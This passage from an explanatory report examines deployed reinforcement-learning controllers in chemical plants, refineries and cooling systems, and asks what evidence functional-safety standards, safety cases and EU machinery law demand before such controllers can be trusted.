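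In an invented example, a plant's old controller makes 100 unsafe demands in 100,000 hours, and the cage catches 99 of them. After retraining, the controller makes only ten in the same period, but three are of a kind the cage cannot catch, so dangerous failures rise from one to three. An engineer who still assumed a miss rate of one in 100 would expect only 0.1 dangerous failures. Engineers therefore have to measure the cage's miss rate again after retraining, using demands that the new controller produces.

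## What have plants run by learned controllers shown?

Learned controllers have run distillation columns, a gas-treatment unit and large cooling systems, in one case for more than four years. Their owners and suppliers report savings of roughly 5 to 40% on particular kinds of energy, and none reports an accident. These deployments show that a learned controller can do useful work for long periods within limits that engineers set. How often it would fail without those limits can't be determined from them, because the published accounts rarely record how often a limit, an interlock or an operator had to correct the controller.

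### ENEOS Materials: the steps before closed-loop control

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber, and its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt the column by suddenly changing the air temperature, and neither PID control nor the plant's model-based control had handled the task. In August 2020 the plant, which then belonged to JSR Corporation, began a project with the automation supplier Yokogawa to test whether reinforcement learning could handle it.

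The engineers first trained the controller on a simulator. Control Global reports they built the simulator from plant data, but Yokogawa (2022) says the plant model came from design information. Design information, unlike plant data, leaves out wear and fouling.

The engineers then compared the controller's output with past operating records. They checked whether its control was stable and how it behaved at times when the plant had run into problems. With live data, they also checked product quality and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain the controller's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training it.

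The stage in which operators typed in the recommendations they accepted lasted six months. Such a stage shows how the real column responds to accepted settings, which a simulator cannot show. It gives much less evidence about rejected settings, because the column never receives them.

Suppose operators rejected 2% of the recommendations (an invented figure). If the controller acted alone every 15 minutes, it would choose about 67 settings in 840 hours that operators would have rejected, and only its limits would stop those settings from reaching the valves. An operator planning a similar project should therefore record every rejection with its reason, and test the rejected settings in simulation before letting the controller act alone.

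When ENEOS Materials closed the loop, rule-based limits constrained the controller's commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation. The companies also planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

### The 35-day run and the four years since

The controller ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. Yokogawa was slightly more guarded in its 2022 announcement, writing that "basically, no human intervention was required".

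In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The absence of takeovers therefore depended partly on how willing people were to let the controller continue, and a more cautious shift might have stopped it.

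After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for almost a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, but a footnote limits the comparison to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were a quarter of the column's total, for example, the overall saving would be 10%.

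The accounts conflict on whether the controller stayed the same. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) also reports that the controller resumed without retraining. But in its customer interview, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway. However, a professor who helped develop the algorithm cited the model's reuse as a sign of robustness, and that argument is much weaker if the plant ran a different version.

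In September 2026, Control Global reported more than four years of operation without "model-related problems". Yokogawa sponsored the article, which reports a talk that Sakura gave at Yokogawa's user conference. Even four uninterrupted years on one column would not bring the failure-rate bound down to the SIL 1 limit, and the four years may cover several versions of the controller. At the time of the interview, the plant was already building a new model, which staff hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They planned to go back to the existing model if the new one did not work.

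### Two units at the Kawasaki refinery

ENEOS Corporation, a separate company in the same group, uses learned control at its Kawasaki refinery, with a system it developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021) reports that the partners first ran a butadiene extraction unit autonomously for two days. That was the month before the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, so Yokogawa's claim to a world first depends on how one defines the achievement.

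Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that the unit has run continuously under the system since January 2023. The controller monitors 13 key quantities, such as temperature, pressure and product condition, and adjusts nine valves at once. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation of Crude Oil* (2024), a second system began operating the refinery's crude distillation unit in January 2024. It monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves.

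The crude unit is a harder test than a single column with two valves because a refinery switches between crude oils with different properties, and each switch disturbs the whole unit. The partners say that the controller kept the unit stable through these switches and did better than manual operation, but their announcements include no figures for savings, product quality or interventions. ENEOS now describes both systems as in regular operation. A company is unlikely to keep using a controller that causes constant trouble, so regular use is some evidence of reliability, but little evidence about rare failures.

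### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several learned controllers were running part of the Fadhili gas plant. They use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the controller of the Yokkaichi column. The unit they control washes natural gas with a liquid containing amines to remove acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then heats the liquid with steam so that it can be reused.

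Yokogawa built a simulator and used it to train the controllers and evaluate their reliability. According to Engineer Live, a trade magazine, the simulated tests covered a wide range of disturbances and how the controllers behaved near their boundaries. Yokogawa then introduced the controllers in three phases, one part of the unit at a time, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied.

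Introducing learned controllers gradually limits the harm from a bad one, but a controller that performs well in one phase may not do so in the next. If one controller sets the flow of amine and another later takes over the steam flow, the second changes the conditions in which the first one works. Engineers therefore need to test the controllers together after each addition.

Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15% lower use of amine and steam, about 5% lower power use and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. It calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way. The announcement does not give the running time, the baseline for the savings or the number of interventions. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, which makes this one of the most hazardous deployments described here, but less safety evidence has been published for it than for most of the others.

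### Google's data centres

From 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used a learned system to recommend cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints.

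Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The system estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards actions with low confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against constraints set by the operators, and the local control system checks the action again against its own constraints.
- Monitoring continues during operation to detect any violation of the constraints.
- A violation automatically moves the cooling system to a neutral state.
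- Transfers of control are smooth, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud software and the data centre communicate constantly.
- Conventional rules can take over whenever AI control ends.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each expansion would expose the controller to conditions its existing record does not cover.

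The reported improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data. They measured the improvement against performance before AI control, so it has the same weakness as Evonik's before-and-after steam figure.

Researchers disagree about whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it without a public primary source showing that it was not simply predictive control. The 2018 description fits either reading, since both methods can use a network to predict energy use and a search to find the best action. DeepMind's later paper on commercial buildings supports calling the system reinforcement learning, because it describes its own core reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's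 data centres. The label changes little for a safety engineer, because in either case a fitted network chooses the commands, and an error in its predictions can produce a bad one.

### DeepMind and Trane in two commercial facilities

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of a learned controller on real equipment. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The two sites were a university's cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the learned controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, and conventional controllers carried them out.

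The team had no accurate simulator, so it trained the networks on records from the facilities. At the start, Trane's rule-based controller had produced less than a year of data, and many settings never changed in it. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand without using the controller's actions. Their average prediction error was low, but they were useless for choosing an action. The tank records described earlier, in which outflow always follows level, cause the same problem.

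Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing whether the predictions changed correctly when they altered one action. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at low demand but less at high demand. A network that predicts the same energy use for one chiller as for two fails the test. The team eventually combined many of these tests into a single score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also gave each network fewer inputs and trained on data from the learned controller's operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

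#### How the controller handled constraints

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints by never proposing a forbidden setting. For the measurement constraints, it had to predict the effect of each setting, because a permitted setting might still make the water too warm a few minutes later.

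At each step the software generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten networks predicted the result of each one. For an upper limit u, the controller kept a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ u

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), and the networks' predictions of its peak temperature average 44.6 °F for each of two combinations. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 °F for the first combination and 0.6 °F for the second, adding it to the average gives 44.9 °F and 45.2 °F, so the controller keeps the first and discards the second. From the remaining combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but less certain combination to learn from the result.

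This filter works only as well as the predictions. Ten networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake, and their small standard deviation would then make an unsafe action look certain to be safe. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers used fixed rules rather than the networks to set the number of running chillers.

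Writing the constraints took much longer than one would expect from the formula. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to express every limit mathematically. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's controller broke them too, so the engineers relaxed them. This was reasonable where long experience had shown that controller's behaviour to be harmless. In a chemical plant, however, someone would need to check each relaxed limit against the hazard it was meant to prevent.

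Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off by hand. It then stayed off until Trane turned it back on by hand, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers.

#### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months, and the two controllers normally ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence of a saving than a comparison with last year's bills or with manual operation, because both controllers ran under similar conditions and Trane's rules had been tuned beforehand.

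At one site, the researchers also published how well each controller met the constraints on measurements. The learned controller met them most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The researchers mention that control went back to Trane's rules, but not how many times. They also left out the first two hours after each change of controller, which makes the energy comparison fairer, but a safety engineer would want to examine those hours closely.

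Two features of the trials limit what they show about reliability. The team retrained the model every day, so no version ran unchanged for more than about a day. The controller also learned to compensate for faulty sensors. In one example, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F, the upper limit allowed. This saved energy. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same setting could produce water 2 °F above the limit until the model adapted. Process plant operators should therefore check the learned controller whenever sensors are serviced.

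### Who has examined the claims?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or bought the controllers. The Japanese government has published material on some of the projects, but this material is not an independent evaluation of their operation. A summary of reliability assessments from Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA, 2021) includes the Yokogawa and Kawasaki projects, but it dates from March 2021, ten months before the Yokkaichi controller began its 35-day run. A later casebook from METI, the economy ministry, draws on interviews with the companies.

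The ministry also subsidised the Yokkaichi trial. Two of the people behind it, one from Yokogawa and one from the plant's owner, had served together on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on evaluating AI for plant safety. That experience probably prepared them well to run a careful project, but it also means the guidelines cannot be treated as an outside check on the trial.

In an independent survey, Rawat describes the Trane trials as two live field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. Rawat also finds that field uses of reinforcement learning outside games, language models and robotics are rare, and that few are adequately documented. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly report in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that researchers seldom use real systems, and then mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy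 management. Work on power grids relies mostly on simulation.

### What the published records leave out

The table compares what the companies have published about savings with what they have published about corrections.

| Deployment | Running time | Savings | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 35 days, then over four years with shutdowns | 40% of the steam used for level control | No takeover in the first 35 days; no later count |
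| Kawasaki butadiene unit | Since January 2023 | No figure | No figure |
| Kawasaki crude unit | Since January 2024 | No figure | No figure |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not given | 10–15% of amine and steam, 5% of power | "Significant decrease", no count |
| Google data centres | Some months by August 2018 | About 30% | No figure |
| Two Trane sites | Three months each, on alternate days | 9% and 13% | Constraint results for one site; no count of hand-backs |

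The companies also chose tasks that suited the method. Sakura explained that ENEOS Materials looked for a process that needed frequent manual adjustment, had a clear objective and produced useful data, and left alone the loops that PID control already handled well. This is good engineering, but the 40% saving over manual valve adjustment is therefore not evidence of what a learned controller would save on those loops.

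Companies have less reason to publish a trial that went badly. Suppose that 20 operators each set out to run a learned controller for a year. Five switch theirs off after a serious failure and publish nothing, while the other 15 report a year without problems. A reader who applied the 3/t rule to those 15 years would conclude that failures occur less than once in five years of operation. Across all 20 controllers, the rate was more than one in four years, because there were five failures in less than 20 years of operation. The bound is wrong because the failed trials are missing, and more successful reports would make it look more certain without correcting it.

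The accounts also do not separate the controller's performance from that of the limits around it. At Yokkaichi, the product could have stayed within specification whether the rule-based limits blocked a dangerous command every day or never did in four years. The difference matters to another operator who wants to copy the controller but has different limits, or wants to relax the limits to save more energy.

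Operators could supply this information without new experiments. For each control step, they would log the command the controller proposed, the command that reached the valve, and the reason for any difference. They would also log every alarm, interlock trip and manual switch-off, including times when an operator asked to stop the controller and a colleague advised against it.

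## What proof do safety standards and law ask for?

Safety standards and law require far more proof when a learned component performs a safety function than when it only optimises production and a conventional system provides the safety function. IEC 61508 gives almost no guidance on artificial intelligence, and the specification meant to fill that gap is still in draft. From January 2027, an outside body will have to assess some learned safety components in the European Union. If a learned controller only optimises production, its operator must still show that the controller's mistakes do not overload the conventional safety system.

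### Optimising production or performing the safety function

A safety function brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. In the tank, the interlock performs a safety function by shutting off the feed when the liquid level is high. The learned controller that sets the valve does not perform one, provided nobody relies on it to prevent an overflow. If engineers replaced the interlock's logic with a neural network, the network would have to meet a SIL because it would perform the safety function.

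The applicable standard depends on the industry. The Norwegian university NTNU (2024) lists IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for manufacturing, and IEC 61508 for companies that develop safety products. Engineers analyze the plant's hazards and risks to set the safety integrity level (SIL) of each safety function.

A controller that only optimises production still affects this analysis, because it influences how often the interlock has to act. Suppose the operator accepts one overflow in 500 years. If the controller causes one demand on the interlock every ten years, the interlock can be allowed to fail at most once in 50 demands, which is within SIL 1. If a learned controller causes one demand a year, the limit becomes one failure in 500 demands, which requires an SIL 2 interlock, even though the learned controller itself has no SIL.

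IEC 61508 also limits how reliable engineers may assume such a controller to be. Unless they develop it as a safety system, they cannot claim that it fails dangerously less than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). They need data to support the rate they claim, and a newly trained network has no operating record.

### IEC 61508 on artificial intelligence

The software part of IEC 61508 rates development techniques by their suitability at each SIL. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at every higher level. Developers can still use a "not recommended" technique if they document a reason that the assessor accepts.

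The entry appears to concern AI that corrects faults in a running system, so engineers can dispute whether it covers a neural network that performs a safety function. KAN is the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* finds no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and reports that the revision then in progress would not add any.

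The standard's general requirements still apply, but they are hard to meet with a learned component. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that conventional safety arguments rely on showing that a system behaves predictably and safely across all its functions. AI developers use very different methods from those the standards recommend, so they need other arguments for safety.

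### The three uses in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on the subject. It is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides when to shut off the feed
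- conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, such as an interlock behind a learned controller
- AI tools that help engineers design and develop safety functions

The report also includes an example classification by usage level. The middle column of the table gives its criteria, and the tank examples are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
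|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network shuts off the feed |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to do so | A network reports that the interlock's sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool writes the interlock's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision | A tool suggests tests for the interlock |
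| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A learned controller changes how often the interlock must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on a separate computer forecasts energy prices |

A second scale describes how well engineers can verify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, engineers have to use additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

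*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical national edition, combines the two scales in its full table. At levels A to C, there is no known suitable set of methods for Class III technology, and engineers may train the AI only during development. At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for every class, and the AI may keep learning in operation.

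This puts many learned controllers in a stricter category than their owners might expect. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Separating the computers stops the tank's controller from altering the interlock's program, but the controller can still raise the water high enough that the interlock must act. To claim level D, the operator would also have to show that something reliably limits the controller's behaviour.

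### The drafts of ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, will build on the 2024 report. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, says that Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses and that engineers are to apply it alongside existing safety standards. A second DIN entry describes Part 2 as guidance with the same scope. Both German projects began in February 2025, and the entries list the documents as planned, with no publication date.

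Part 3 of TS 22440 contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry, which lists no later stage. A supplier therefore cannot yet offer compliance with a published TS 22440 as evidence, and the drafts may still change.

How much to require of AI that provides less risk reduction than SIL 1 is an open question. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers reports that some people want light regulation for such systems. The contributor argues that developers should at least manage requirements, control versions and have solid proof that the concept works, because they are often satisfied once a model has behaved well on some data. The answer would matter for the plants described earlier, since most of their learned controllers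 are below SIL 1 or outside the scale.

### EU machinery law and "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It governs machinery when a manufacturer places it on the market, so how much of a process plant it covers depends on which equipment counts as machinery. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, but six categories need an outside assessor. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), one category is safety components that perform their safety functions through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another is machines with such systems built in, although the assessment then covers only those systems.

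The regulation does not define "self-evolving", which has led to a dispute over whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation or also networks that engineers train and then freeze. Most learned components in machinery are frozen, so the broader reading would extend the rule from a few products to most of them.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading. It says the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, and that a frozen network is as hard to predict as one that is still learning. Intertek would gain from this reading because it sells assurance for AI systems. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading, because a frozen network always computes the same function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also separates learning during development from learning in operation, which shows that drafters can easily state the distinction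 when they want to. The rule's purpose gives the broad reading some support, since a frozen network that fails to detect a worker is also dangerous. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a manufacturer that chooses the narrow reading may have to get an outside assessment later.

The answer also affects duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product falls in a group that needs third-party assessment. That group includes products whose manufacturers can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards. A frozen network that does not count as "self-evolving" may therefore also fall outside the high-risk rules, unless the machine is in that group for another reason.

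### The 2026 amendment

Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, the Commission must write the duties for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply from 2 August 2028. Previously, the AI Act would have imposed these duties directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation. They include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that the amendment keeps these duties but reorganises them, and that their effect depends on texts the Commission has yet to write. Until standards for AI in machinery appear, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

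Under the European Union's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control is not a safety component, but this exemption does not cover AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

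Whether a learned controller qualifies for the exemption depends on how one reads "would endanger". The owner of the tank could argue that a bad command endangers nobody because the interlock stops the feed. An inspector could reply that interlocks sometimes fail and that the controller determines how often the plant depends on them. The wording leaves unclear which protections a manufacturer may take into account. A manufacturer that claims the exemption should therefore have the demand-rate calculation ready, and not rely on having marketed the controller as "optimisation".

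### Guidance in the United Kingdom and the United States

The 2026 amendment applies to machinery in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. In a memorandum published by the Department for the Economy, the UK government says it plans to align British machinery law with the 2023 regulation and consider AI requirements as part of that work. The government expects few machines to meet the high-risk test at present.

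British authorities already require owners to show, where necessary, that a system is safe. According to the IET, owners of well-established technology normally do this by following standards, and where no such standards exist, they can argue from first principles. The IET advises a precautionary approach when the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. It divides the argument for an AI system into ten "pillars", including data, security, human factors and maintenance, but warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

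In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with agencies from Australia, the UK and other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The document advises operators to understand the risks of AI, check that each use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. It is advice, and it gives no method for proving that a learned controller fails rarely enough.

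### How a safety case assembles the evidence

When no standard prescribes the proof, engineers usually write a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of the approach. UL 4600 sets out for assessors what a thorough case must address, but meeting it does not guarantee a safe product.

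A case for the tank might begin with the claim that the level stays at or below 3.0 m. The engineer divides this into smaller claims until each one can be checked.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The inflow never exceeds 0.03 | Flow records and the size of the feed pipe | A new feed pump |
| The valve responds promptly | Step tests on the plant | A 60 s delay |
| The controller keeps the modelled level within the limit | Mathematical proof | An error in the tank equation |
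| The installed program matches the one in the proof | Comparison of outputs on the control computer | Retraining or a software update |
| The interlock fails at most once in 50 demands | Regular test demands | A sensor shared with the controller |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, is a rare example of a complete published safety case for a learned component. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car and came out of a later phase of the SMILE project. The team also published the software. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that runs from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment.

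The top claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A radar first detects an object on a collision course. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the input cage, rebuilds the image. If the rebuilt image is poor, the cage rejects the input and SMIRK does not brake.

The team turned the top claim into numerical requirements. The network must recognise pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy, and in 99% of sequences of five successive images it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. A network that only just met the first requirement would fail the second if its misses were independent, because about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, four times the number allowed. Real misses also tend to come in runs, since successive images are nearly identical. A plant engineer has the same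 reason to limit consecutive bad commands as well as the average error.

The evidence consists of synthetic images and simulated drives. The team tested the network on images kept out of training and examined the results separately for near and distant pedestrians, for people walking and running, and for men, women and children. Separate results can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the average. The team also tested the complete system in the simulator, including with objects other than pedestrians. The team concluded that SMIRK is safe within its stated conditions.

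The team acknowledges that those conditions are narrow. SMIRK operates on a straight road in clear daylight with a single pedestrian and no other traffic, and the safety case does not cover a real car. The training and test images both come from Pro-SiVIC, one of the two simulators that gave conflicting results on dangerous cases in the comparison described earlier, so an error in that simulator could affect both training and testing.

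The cage's fallback also limits how much of the safety argument a process engineer can reuse. SMIRK's safety argument treats needless braking as the main hazard and leaves the driver responsible for stopping, so the system can safely do nothing when an image looks unfamiliar. A reactor's cooling controller has no driver to step in, and doing nothing may be the most dangerous response. The engineer could keep the argument's structure but would need to identify the plant's own hazards, design new fallbacks and gather new evidence.

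### Machine learning and safety engineering

A National Academies committee finds that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile before learned components can safely deliver their benefits. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to improve the average score of a single component, whereas safety engineers start from the whole system and its hazards, and expect to trace each requirement to a part that fulfils it. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap between good benchmark scores and the low failure rates that safety-critical systems need.

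Rare events make the conflict worse. A training algorithm lowers its average error by doing well on common cases, even if it does worse on unusual ones, which are often the ones safety engineers care about most. As a remedy, the National Academies describe development by scenario, in which engineers list the situations the system will meet and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where a failure would do more harm. They then collect enough data to meet every target. For a distillation column, the list could include start-up, loss of cooling and a change of feed. Good results over months of normal operation then could not compensate for a poor response to lost cooling.

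The committee also wants a separate team to set the data requirements for verification and collect the data. If two teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is a good sign the requirements are right. The cage experiments described earlier had no such team, and the designers tested their own work.

The findings describe what was known at the end of 2024 and draw heavily on computer vision. The committee warns that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complex systems, but that some of them may behave unstably. This warning applies more directly to process control.

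### Does a cage free the learned controller from strict requirements?

Supporters of cages argue that a simple, verified mechanism can meet the safety requirements, letting developers treat the learned controller as ordinary software. Heckemann and colleagues proposed this split for cars, and it resembles the conventional protection of AI-controlled equipment in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The National Academies support the underlying idea, since they want engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned parts cannot. The approach is also practical, because an engineer can test an interlock hundreds of times but cannot wait 34 years to collect a controller's operating record.

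The argument works only if the cage is a safety function. If the operator relies on it to prevent an accident, the cage needs its own SIL, an independent sensor and evidence that it can bring the plant to a safe state from any state the controller may put it in.

An input cage raises a further difficulty because it often contains machine learning. It then performs part of the safety function and belongs at level A, the strictest usage level. The National Academies explain that a novelty detector can miss an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data in a feature that never varied during training. Engineers can hold back some known kinds of novelty as a test, but cannot confirm before deployment that future kinds will resemble them. An output cage with a fixed limit on the level avoids this problem but needs a correct model of the plant.

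A human supervisor is not an easy substitute. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious. A rule that puts a person in charge also does not help the operators at Yokkaichi who asked to stop the controller tell whether they were right to worry.

Even with an excellent cage, the operator still has to justify the demand rate. The operator can relax the development rules for the learned controller, but has to count its unsafe commands and recalculate the required SIL when that count rises.
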